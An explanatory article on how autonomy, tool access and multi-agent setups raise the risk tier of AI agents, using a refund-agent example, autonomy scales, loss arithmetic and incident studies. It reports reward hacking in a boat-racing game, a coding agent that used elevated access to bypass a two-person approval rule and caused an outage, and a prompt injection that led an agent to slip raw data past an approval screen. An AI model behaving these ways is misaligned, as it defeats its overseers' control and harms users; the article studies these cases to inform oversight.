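# How Autonomy, Tool Access and Multi-Agent Operation Raise the Risk Tier of AI Agents

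## Risk tiers and what changes when an AI system can act

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can take actions such as editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. A plain chatbot only produces text. Companies, universities and governments that use or regulate AI often group systems into tiers by level of risk, and the tier determines the oversight a system needs. The lowest tier might require a short checklist, and the highest a formal review and a tested off switch. Many of these organizations now have to decide which tier agents belong in.

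Tier elevation means placing an agent in a higher risk tier than its purpose or data would suggest because it acts without approval, can change outside systems, or works with other agents. The practice is based on the claim that autonomy multiplies the risk a system already carries.

Organisations sort AI systems into risk tiers because they lack the time and skilled people to examine every system closely. Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* contrasts a personal writing assistant with a system that screens student admissions. Staff who deploy low- and moderate-risk systems on approved tools can certify those systems themselves, while every high-risk system goes through a data risk assessment. Stanford chose this design to keep review from becoming a bottleneck. The Responsible AI Institute, which publishes AI governance tools, says that an organisation that doesn't classify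 its systems either over-controls the harmless ones or under-controls the dangerous ones.

### Same purpose, different powers

The obvious ways to sort AI systems are by what they are for and by how sensitive their data is. Both matter. A wrong answer from a medical triage tool can do far more damage than a wrong answer from a meeting summariser. But neither criterion captures what a system is able to do. Take a retailer that builds a refund agent in four versions:

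- **Version 1** answers customers' questions from an order database that it can read but cannot change.
- **Version 2** drafts refunds, and an employee approves each one before any money moves.
- **Version 3** issues refunds and emails customers by itself.
- **Version 4** is a coordinating agent that directs separate order, refund and email agents, with no approval at any point.

All four versions help customers with refunds and draw on the same order records, so a scheme based only on purpose or only on data puts them in one tier. But if the agent misreads the returns policy, version 1 gives a customer a wrong answer, which the customer can dispute, while version 3 pays out a mistaken refund and may do so several hundred times before anyone checks the accounts.

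Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agent products, draw the line in the same place: chatbots often cause harm through a person who acts on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. Even the risk to data changes. As IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) points out, an agent can wrongly alter records as well as leak them. (IMDA is Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and the framework is its guidance for organisations that deploy agents.)

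Data sensitivity remains vital in Stanford University's *Know Your Risks*, but the revised risk tiers also take account of a system's actions and tools, its influence on decisions, its exposure to outsiders and its autonomy. Low-tier systems typically search, retrieve and summarise information. The ability to take actions that staff cannot easily undo is a sign of a high-tier system.

### Agents, tools and the people around them

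Researchers and companies have not agreed on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. IMDA also finds no consensus and instead lists common features, which are some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps towards a goal set by a user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a looser definition that includes any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Version 1 of the refund agent is a borderline case under some of these definitions and version 3 is an agent under all of them, but the list of tools matters more for tiering than the label does.

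A tool is a function or service that an agent can call, such as a database query, an email account or a payment system. Some tools only retrieve information, while others require write access, which is permission to change, create, send or delete something. Developers connect tools to a model with a layer of code called scaffolding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this combination lets agents plan, remember details and pursue goals with much less human oversight or assistance. A narrow tool might only look up a single order number. Computer-use agents, as IMDA describes them, have much broader access because they operate a screen and a browser by clicking and typing, so they can do whatever a person could do at the same machine.

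In a multi-agent system, two or more agents pass work, information or instructions to one another. IMDA describes three simple patterns. Agents can work in sequence, with each one's output feeding the next; a supervising agent can call specialised agents much as it would call tools; or a "swarm" of agents can work at the same time and hand tasks over when needed. Version 4 follows the supervisor pattern. This can be safer because each agent can have narrow permissions. For example, the email agent doesn't need access to the payment system. But that benefit may not hold when one agent directs all the others.

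An agent has a *human in the loop* when a person must approve an action before it happens, and a *human on the loop* when a person watches and can step in but the agent does not wait for approval. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) treats these as successive steps down in supervision, followed by operation with no real-time oversight. Version 2 has a human in the loop for every refund. Version 3 has a human on the loop only if the retailer gives someone the job of watching it and the means to stop it, so having an accountant check a log at the end of the month is not enough.

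### Autonomy and action-space

It is easy to speak of an agent as "powerful" and leave it there. IMDA separates two things that the word runs together. Action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. IMDA illustrates the difference with a software engineering agent in four configurations:

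| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read a specific one; cannot write to files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and modifies files, but only with human approval at each step, under a fixed procedure, or both |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a problem; has no write access and cannot reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features and fixes independently |

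The bottom-left agent works without asking anyone, but its worst mistake is probably a bad diagnosis that an engineer would still have to act on. The top-right agent could do a lot of damage, but a person must approve each change. Only the bottom-right agent has wide powers and can use them without approval.

The World Economic Forum (2025) uses "authority" for what IMDA calls action-space, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses "agency". The Forum gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which has medium autonomy and low authority in a fairly simple environment. A personal digital assistant that works across several systems and acts for its user needs much more scrutiny. Feng, McDonald and Zhang give the example of an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can call only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and low agency.

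Separating action-space from autonomy gives the retailer two remedies if version 3 seems too risky. The retailer can shrink the action-space by capping the size of a refund or withdrawing the email account, or it can reduce autonomy by having an employee approve each payment again.

The sources define autonomy differently. Feng and colleagues count only the user's involvement. IMDA also counts instructions, so an agent that must follow a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its judgement, even if nobody approves either agent's steps. A version 3 that refunds any unopened item returned within 30 days, and nothing else, would be highly autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition and much less so by IMDA's. Someone grading an agent should record both the user's involvement and the agent's instructions, because a strict rule limits which mistakes the agent can make, while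 an approval step gives a person the chance to catch them.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose a five-level scale, with each level named after the role left to the user. Liu and colleagues trace such scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level automation scale for undersea teleoperation and to SAE J3016, the six-level standard for driving automation. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) describes the SAE levels as allocating responsibility between human and machine.

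| Level and user's role | Who does the work | What control the user has | Examples, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user plans; the agent helps on request | Calls on the agent, or approves its suggestions before it acts | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2, collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Can edit the agent's work and take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
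| L3, consultant | The agent plans and does most tasks, and asks for expertise and preferences | Gives feedback and requests changes, perhaps without being able to take over | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| L4, approver | The agent works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves or rejects, and may set in advance what needs approval | Devin, Manus |
| L5, observer | The agent does everything | Reads activity logs and can use an emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

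Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools, computer and request the same at every level to show that the levels describe the user's relationship with the agent, not the model's ability. In their example, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At L1 the user runs the research, and the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on demand. At L3 the agent drafts a research plan, revises it after comments and checks its references with the user as it goes. At L5 the user sends the request and receives a finished report with code analysis and charts.

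The agent contacts an L4 "approver" only when it is blocked or about to take an action that someone has marked as consequential. The name can misleadingly suggest someone who signs off every step, which is the kind of control a user has at L1. Version 2 of the refund agent is L1 if the employee steers each case and the agent only prepares the form. With the same approval button, it looks much more like L4 if the agent investigates the claim, decides the amount and stops only for a signature.

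The scale also doesn't fit every workplace neatly. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. At a refund desk that is often the customer, who should not be approving the payment, so the retailer has to grade the employee's role instead. Version 4 is harder to grade because the refund agent acts only when the coordinating agent calls on it. That could nominally make it L1, with the coordinating agent as its operator, even though no person is involved. A risk tier needs to reflect what people can see and stop, so the retailer has to grade the whole system.

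Real products often span several levels. Staufer and colleagues applied the scale to the agents in their index, using public information up to the end of 2025. Chat assistants were mostly at L1 to L3, and browser agents at L4 or L5. On business platforms, people build an agent at L1 or L2, with the software helping, but the finished agent often runs at L3 to L5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change. ChatGPT's single interface ranged from passive question-answering at L1 to autonomous actions on websites at L4, and users may not anticipate which level their request will involve. A single tier assigned to a whole product will therefore be wrong for some of its uses.

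### Autonomy as a design choice

Developers need not give a more capable model more autonomy. They can keep a very capable model at a low level of autonomy by making it consult the user before each action, and Feng and colleagues add that a weaker one can reasonably run alone on simple, well-defined tasks. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn this into a procedure for their employer, ExxonMobil. Reviewers first grade what an agent can do, which sets a ceiling on what it may be allowed to do. They then decide what it may do, based on the possible impact, how easily people can reverse its actions and who answers for them. For example, people can restore the earlier state after a coding agent changes files under version control, but not after an agent sends commands to an industrial chemical process. The paper compares agents to employees, who may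 be able to do a task alone but still need a manager's approval.

Developers share this choice with users. Anthropic regards autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model, the product and the user together, and its figures on Claude Code, its coding agent, support that view. By default, the product asks the user to approve each action. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, roughly 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, whereas improved capability alone should have produced jumps. These numbers come from one product, used overwhelmingly for programming, and Anthropic itself calls the length of a stretch an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Still, they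 show how autonomy can increase as people use a product. If a busy employee at the retailer switches on automatic approval, version 2 becomes very close to version 3, even though the model, purpose and data stay the same.

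## Why autonomy is treated as a multiplier of risk

The argument starts from a common definition of risk as the likelihood that something goes wrong multiplied by the impact if it does. A 1% chance of losing $50 is an expected loss of 50 cents, and that figure doubles if either the chance or the sum doubles. Lassiter and Bent report that Rabanser and colleagues apply this definition to agents by multiplying the probability that an agent violates a constraint by the expected severity of the violation. Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework is less specific, describing risk only as "a function of" likelihood and impact.

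IMDA does specify which features of an agent affect likelihood and which affect impact:

| Factor | Affects | Riskier case, compared with a safer one |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Uses its own judgement at every step, not a set procedure |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy, not just listing action points from a meeting |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Several agents interact and hand over work, not one agent following a sequence |
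| Outside provider | Likelihood | A vendor's agent with limited transparency, not one built in-house |
| Access to external systems | Both | Reads untrusted web pages and sends data to other companies, not confined to internal systems |
| Domain and use case | Impact | Executes financial transactions, not meeting summaries |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Handles customers' personal data, not public information |
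| Scope of actions | Impact | Writes to a database, not only reads it |
| Reversibility | Impact | Emails people outside the organisation, not scheduling meetings that staff can move |

External access affects both terms because the connection works in both directions. A web page may contain a prompt injection, which is text an outsider has planted to make the agent follow their instructions. A hijacked or merely mistaken agent can use its outgoing connections to leak data or overload someone else's system.

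If risk is the likelihood of an error multiplied by its severity, a factor that raises one multiplies the effect of a factor that raises the other. Suppose that removing approval makes an uncaught error four times as likely, and that write access makes each error three times as harmful. Together they raise the risk twelvefold, whereas adding the two increases (300% and 200%) would raise it only sixfold. Autonomy therefore adds the most risk in agents that can already do a lot of damage.

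Factors that affect the same term in the definition of risk do not necessarily multiply. IMDA includes both autonomy and task complexity because each makes an agent less predictable, so an assessor who counts both in full may count some of the same unpredictability twice. The multiplication also comes from the definition of risk rather than from observation. IMDA illustrates each factor but does not measure how much any of them matters.

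### The refund agent in numbers

Suppose the retailer's refund agent handles 1,000 cases a day and gets ten of them wrong, and each error costs $50. In version 2, an employee reviews every refund and catches 80% of the errors, so two get through and the retailer loses $100 a day. In version 3, nobody reviews the refunds, so all ten errors get through and the retailer loses $500 a day.

The general formula is:

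expected loss = cases × error rate × (1 − c) × loss per error

Here c is the share of errors the reviewer catches. If the agent starts handling more expensive goods, so that each error costs $200, the daily loss is $400 with approval and $2,000 without it. Removing the reviewer multiplies the loss by five whether errors cost $200 or the earlier, lower amount, but the daily loss it adds grows from $400 to $1,600.

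The factor of five comes entirely from the reviewer. With a reviewer, a share 1 − c of the errors gets through. Without one, all of them do. Removing the reviewer therefore multiplies the loss by 1/(1 − c):

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Effect of removing the reviewer |
|---|---|
| 10% | Loss × 1.1 |
| 50% | Loss × 2 |
| 80% | Loss × 5 |
| 95% | Loss × 20 |
| 99% | Loss × 100 |

An employee who clicks "approve" on nearly everything might catch 10% of errors. Removing that employee adds little risk, because the retailer was already bearing almost all of it. A scheme that lowers an agent's tier for any approval step will therefore place some agents too low. The scheme needs an estimate of c, the share of errors a reviewer catches, which varies widely between reviewers.

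The formula also simplifies by holding the agent's error rate constant. IMDA expects an agent that uses its own judgement to make more errors than one that follows a procedure. If the extra freedom raises version 3's error rate from 1% to 2%, its daily loss at $50 an error becomes $1,000, ten times the loss with approval.

Errors also vary in size. Suppose that eight of the ten daily errors cost $25 each and two cost $150, which again makes $500. A reviewer who concentrates on large refunds might catch both $150 errors and six of the $25 ones. The reviewer still catches 80% of the errors, but only $50 of losses remains, so removing the reviewer multiplies the loss by ten. By contrast, a reviewer who catches typing mistakes but misses fraud may prevent a much smaller share of the losses than of the errors.

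Autonomy can increase the impact of a failure as well as its likelihood, although IMDA's table lists it only under likelihood. An employee who approves each refund might notice a repeated mistake on the first morning. Version 3, which issues refunds without approval, can repeat the mistake until someone checks the accounts.

### Errors over many steps

The refund calculation treats each case as one decision, but agents often take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that makes up an inventory figure and, in later steps, orders far too much or too little stock as a result.

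If each step goes wrong with probability e, and the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps go right is (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, the figures are as follows:

| Steps | Chance of an error, no review | Chance of an uncaught error, 80% caught at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 9.5% |
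| 100 | 63.4% | 18.1% |

An error rate that sounds tolerable for one step makes a mistake more likely than not over 100 steps. Without a reviewer, failure is 5 times as likely over one step and 3.5 times as likely over 100. The ratio shrinks because a probability cannot exceed 100%, but the expected number of uncaught errors is still 5 times higher without review.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Real agents probably violate this assumption often. At one extreme, an agent might misread the returns policy in 1% of tasks and then get every step of those tasks wrong. The chance of failure would stay at 1% however long the task was. If one error makes later errors more likely, as with the inventory figure, the chance of at least one error stays the same, but a failed task does more damage. The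 formula also assumes that the agent never corrects itself. A coding agent that runs tests after each change will fix some of its own mistakes, so the table overstates the chance that its finished work contains an error.

The formula therefore predicts a particular agent's failure rate poorly, but it explains why a long stretch of unreviewed work deserves more caution than a single unreviewed action, even when each step looks safe.

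### Arguments for limiting autonomy

An expected-loss calculation requires an error rate and a price for each error. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, are concerned with harms for which nobody has either figure yet. They identify four characteristics that make a system more "agentic", especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
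- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a human in the loop.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if it had a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another over time.

Autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact. Chan and colleagues do not treat it as sufficient for agency. They class many factory robots as autonomous but not agentic, because the robots work for long periods without an operator but stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

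A badly specified goal is more dangerous when an AI system acts without a person approving each action. Developers trained one system to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it learned to score highly by driving in circles, never finishing the course. It exploited the gap between its objective and what the developers wanted, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. This does no harm in a game, but Chan and colleagues warn that the same failure could have extremely negative results in finance, health care or law. A person who had to approve each action might notice that the system was going in circles.

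The paper also describes harms that build up from decisions that are each too small to worry anyone. It cites evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Institutions might likewise hand over decisions gradually, with no single transfer large enough to cause alarm. People could then struggle to take back control, because understanding one decision would not be enough to understand a long-term plan.

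Chan and colleagues argue that certain harms are foreseeable, and support this with mechanisms and examples. They do not measure harm at different levels of agency, so Liu and colleagues overstate the paper when they cite it as showing that both the likelihood and the severity of harm increase with a system's agency. Chan and colleagues call for ways to measure agency so that researchers can study when it causes harm. They also suggest that society might set a threshold of agency above which a system could not be used in sectors such as energy, finance and criminal justice. Such a threshold would work much like a risk tier.

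Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that more risks arise as people give up more control to an agent, and that developers should stop short of full autonomy. Their five-level scale is based on how much of a program the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths; at the third, it chooses how to use tools; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code beyond the limits that its developers set.

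Mitchell and colleagues examine 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and ask how each changes as autonomy increases. They find three patterns, which can overlap:

- **Inherent risks** come from the underlying model and exist at every level. A model that states falsehoods does so in a chatbot too.
- **Amplified risks** grow with autonomy. Privacy, safety and security are in this group.
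- **Countervailing effects** bring both benefits and risks. A more autonomous agent can save its user more time, but the user may then spend that time untangling its mistakes.

Inaccuracy is an inherent risk that autonomy can multiply. The same inaccurate model might choose the wrong tool at a middle level of autonomy, produce a cascade of errors when it controls a series of steps, and cause damage without clear bounds once it can write its own code. Mitchell and colleagues add that people tend to over-trust a system that is usually right, so they are less likely to notice when it is wrong. In the refund formula, a more reliable agent can therefore lower its reviewer's catch rate.

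Their best-known example is from 1980, when computer systems falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the false alarm. Removing a human check would do the most harm in cases like this, where the potential impact is enormous and the check works. But one case in which people caught the error doesn't show how often they would catch such errors.

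The evidence behind the 14 assessments is also limited. Mitchell and colleagues judged how autonomy would affect each value by drawing on company statements, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, so the paper is a structured argument about foreseeable harm, not a count of harms that happened. Its top level of autonomy also includes the ability to write and run new code, which is part of an agent's action-space, a factor IMDA treats separately from autonomy. Version 3 of the refund agent pays customers without approval, but only through tools the retailer chose, so Mitchell and colleagues would not call it fully autonomous. Their case against full autonomy therefore doesn't rule it out, but their broader claim that risk grows as people give up control still applies.

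### Objections to the multiplier argument

Autonomy isn't a harm in itself. Feng and colleagues imagine an unsupervised calculator agent that has plenty of autonomy but little ability to hurt anyone. This example is consistent with treating autonomy as a multiplier, because autonomy adds little risk when an agent can do little harm. It does count against any scheme that puts an agent in the top tier for high autonomy alone. Such a scheme may still be useful as a precaution when reviewers cannot establish what an agent is able to do, but it will sometimes require formal reviews of agents that can do little harm.

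Another objection is that a machine may make fewer errors than the person it replaces. Suppose that employees who processed refunds alone got 3% of them wrong. At 1,000 cases a day and $50 an error, their mistakes would cost the retailer $1,500 a day, compared with $500 for the unreviewed agent. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some supporters of highly autonomous AI hope it will counterbalance human error and irrationality, and they note that mood, hunger and lack of sleep don't affect an agent's consistency.

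This is a good reason to use the agent, but it does not determine how much oversight the agent needs. A risk tier depends on comparing the same agent with and without review, and with review it loses only $100 a day. To match that without review, the agent would have to cut its error rate from 1% to 0.2%. Errors can also cluster differently at the same average rate. Thirty employees who misread a policy will probably misread it in different ways, while a single agent may make the same mistake in every similar case on the same day.

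Even so, the objection shows that oversight should depend on performance. If an agent's error rate is low enough, reviewing its work prevents little loss, and the reviewers could do more good elsewhere. A tier based only on an agent's design would not change as its error rate fell.

Multiplying a trivial harm leaves it trivial. If each error cost 5 cents instead of $50, removing the reviewer would raise the daily loss from 10 cents to 50. Review also costs money. At one minute a case, checking 1,000 refunds takes almost 17 hours, or about $417 at $25 an hour. That is slightly more than the $400 a day that review saves when an error costs $50, and far less than the $1,600 it saves when an error costs $200. Reviewing every refund is therefore worth the expense only when an error costs $200, even though removing review multiplies the loss by five in both cases.

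Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, applies this reasoning to its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic. An agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software.

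Harms that look trivial can add up across many decisions, as in the rent-setting example. People can also misjudge whether a harm is reversible. Staff can easily undo a password reset, but if the agent gave the new password to an impostor, they cannot take back anything the impostor has already read.

### Do more autonomous agents cause more harm?

If autonomy multiplies risk, more autonomous agents should cause more harm, other things being equal. The available data rarely allow that comparison because they come from very different products, organisations and ways of reporting.

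OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, covers 53 agent projects in its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* (2026). One measure is the number of security advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities). Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* lists the five highest counts: 57 for n8n (a workflow platform), 22 for Claude Code, 15 for AutoGPT, 13 for Dify, and 11 for Roo-Code.

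At face value, these numbers count against the multiplier claim. The Cyber Security News article *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools* reports that OWASP classes n8n and Claude Code as semi-autonomous and AutoGPT as fully autonomous. OWASP also classes browser-use, Skyvern and OpenHands as fully autonomous, but none of them is among the five.

Advisory counts are a poor measure of risk. Popular software attracts more researchers and attackers, so people find more of its flaws. Software that changes often also gives them more flaws to find. n8n has had more than 570 releases over six years, and Claude Code ships roughly one a day. A team that publishes every flaw also looks worse than one that fixes flaws quietly. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, a second-hand summary, reports that OWASP links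 the number of advisories to adoption and community activity as well as autonomy.

Dividing advisory counts by popularity doesn't solve the problem. On the code-hosting site GitHub, n8n and AutoGPT each have about 183,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, but n8n has almost four times as many advisories. That might reflect its age, its use by businesses or its larger number of connections to other software. Stars don't measure how many people run a program or what they let it do. An advisory records a vulnerability, whether or not it has harmed anyone.

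Incident databases come closer to measuring harm, but they also depend on what becomes public. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the financial filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Databases therefore rely heavily on journalists and other outsiders, who are probably more likely to hear about an agent that deletes a company's data than about a bad suggestion that an employee ignored. The study matched incidents to filings by type of risk, so it does not test whether autonomy made harm more likely.

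In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) selected 695 incidents from two public databases and divided them by level of autonomy. In the low-autonomy group, a person took part in each contribution the system made. In the high-autonomy group, the agent took the lead, and people only delegated, approved or observed. Wang and colleagues identified 12 ways in which the interaction between people and agents failed, and all 12 occurred in both groups.

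Higher autonomy changed what form failures took, how far they reached and whether people could undo them. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist during a two-hour conversation, but he could have closed the window at any time. In 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, used an engineer's elevated access to bypass a two-person approval rule and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never used the agent. Such cases suggest that autonomy can increase the impact of failures as well as their likelihood.

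The incidents Wang and colleagues collected cannot show how much autonomy raises risk. They included an incident only if an agent had caused an actual failure or harm, so there are no successful runs for comparison. The collection shows what goes wrong at each level of autonomy, but not how often.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*. Their registry contains 487 public records about AI agents and similar systems, including demonstrations by researchers as well as real failures. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action. The share of these that involved actual harm rises steeply with autonomy, from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. The rest of the data explain why this isn't good evidence for a multiplier:

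| | Assistant | Approval required | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 83 | 25 | 169 | 59 |
| Real-world attacks and failures | 7 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 52 (31%) | 33 (56%) |
| Records with actual harm | 7 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 40 (24%) | 32 (54%) |
| Harm after adjustment, all 487 records | 42% | 41% | 34% | 45% |

The second and third rows are almost the same. Most records about assistants come from researchers who reported or demonstrated a flaw they had found, usually without hurting anyone. Most records about fully autonomous systems come from real-world attacks and failures, where harm is common. The 8% and 54% therefore largely reflect how each record became public.

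For the last row, Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of attacks, failures, vulnerability reports and research demonstrations. The steep rise disappeared. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the adjusted numbers, partly because the approval group contains only one or two records of each kind of real-world event.

The adjustment doesn't disprove the multiplier claim either. If autonomy causes more real-world failures, a larger share of the records about autonomous agents should come from real-world failures, and adjusting for that share would remove part of the effect that the researchers were looking for. The registry also lacks most cases in which approval prevented harm, because people seldom report controls that work. When an employee rejects a mistaken refund, for example, nobody files an incident report. Kumar and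 colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, state that their data do not identify an effect of autonomy.

None of these studies isolates the effect of autonomy on harm. That would require comparing similar agents doing similar work with different amounts of human involvement, and counting all their runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. The retailer could collect such data by randomly assigning low-value cases to version 2 or version 3, auditing a sample from each, and comparing the losses. The result would apply only to that agent, those refunds and those reviewers, but it would replace the assumed 80% catch rate with a measured one.

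## Action without human approval

Schemes that grade autonomy usually place an agent lower if a person has to approve its actions. How much lower depends on which actions need approval. IMDA describes four grades, which draw on Feng and colleagues' five levels:

| Grade | What needs approval | The refund agent at this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | An employee approves each database search, refund and email |
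| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as making a payment; the person can also pause the agent or take over | The agent looks up orders freely, but an employee approves each refund |
| Agent operates, human approves | Only critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | An employee approves refunds over $200 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Nothing, though someone may audit the actions afterwards | An employee reads the refund log |

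The boundary between the two middle grades depends on what an organisation calls "significant" or "critical". Raising the approval threshold for refunds from $20 to $2,000, for example, might reduce the share that go to an employee from most to almost none. An assessor therefore needs to know the threshold and the share of actions that go to a person for approval.

IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits. One of its case studies, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, can read files without approval but needs it to edit them or run commands. Approval to edit lasts for one session, while approval of a command can be permanent for that command or project. One approval can cover many later actions, but CodeBuddy requests approval again if a command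 looks suspicious.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) also grades agents by who takes over when the agent cannot continue. At tier T2, a person approves every material action and sees exactly what it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and hands over to a person when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At T4, nobody approves actions as they happen, but an agent qualifies only if software blocks any action outside set limits and the system has a tested safe state to fall back on. A bank's card-fraud system, which declines payments within milliseconds, is a T4 example.

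### What an approval step does

Suppose the refund agent decides to pay a customer $180. The software around the model holds the payment and shows an employee a description of it. If the employee approves, the payment goes ahead. If the employee refuses, the agent receives the refusal and can stop, ask a question or try something else. The approval step delays the action, informs a person about it and lets that person refuse it.

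The delay from human approval also limits how fast an agent can repeat a mistake. An employee who takes 30 seconds to review each refund can approve at most 120 an hour. Without an approval step, an employee who reads the log afterwards can only repair the damage, which may be easy for a wrong database entry but impossible for a sent email.

The employee also needs to know what the action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient and the tool, and the filename looks ordinary. Nothing in the request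 shows that the file contains the raw rows, which the user wanted to withhold.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
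| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The approval screen with the most information more than halved unsafe approvals and doubled the decision time. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. It is uncertain whether also spelling out the consequence helped. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

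Uninformative prompts also cause trouble outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and attributed 105 of them partly to user review. Automatic approval contributed to 80 and uninformative prompts to 31, with some overlap. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it permits whatever code the script contains.

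### Allowed Autonomy Levels

Zheng and colleagues, who separate what an agent may do from what it can do, grade permission on a scale of Allowed Autonomy Levels from A1 to A5. An agent needs a matching capability level, C1 to C5, to qualify for each:

| Level | The person's role | What the agent may do | What a failure looks like | Capability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Does the work, calling on the agent | One bounded task on request | A local error that the same person can correct | C1: recognises patterns |
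| A2, "instructions on" | Gives instructions and makes the decisions | Analyse and recommend | Bad advice that leads to a worse decision | C2: reasons well enough to advise |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | Carry out a workflow of several steps | An unwanted action, which supervision or reversal can contain | C3: plans and uses tools for a defined task |
| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits in advance | Carry out open-ended work, including irreversible actions | A flaw in the goals or limits | C4: plans a whole workflow from a goal |
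| A5, "mind off" | Sets policy | Make and carry out decisions across an organisation | A breakdown in governance | C5: runs and adapts an operation by itself |

Reviewers choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the application needs a redesign.

Zheng and colleagues base the level on accountability because someone has to answer for what the agent does. At A3, a supervisor can answer for an action because they had the chance to stop or reverse it. At A4, nobody watches the individual steps, so responsibility moves to the people who set the goals and limits. An organisation that isn't prepared to accept that responsibility should not grant A4. Reversibility matters because it lets supervisors undo errors they missed at first. If an agent may take irreversible actions alone, its limits have to be right before it starts.

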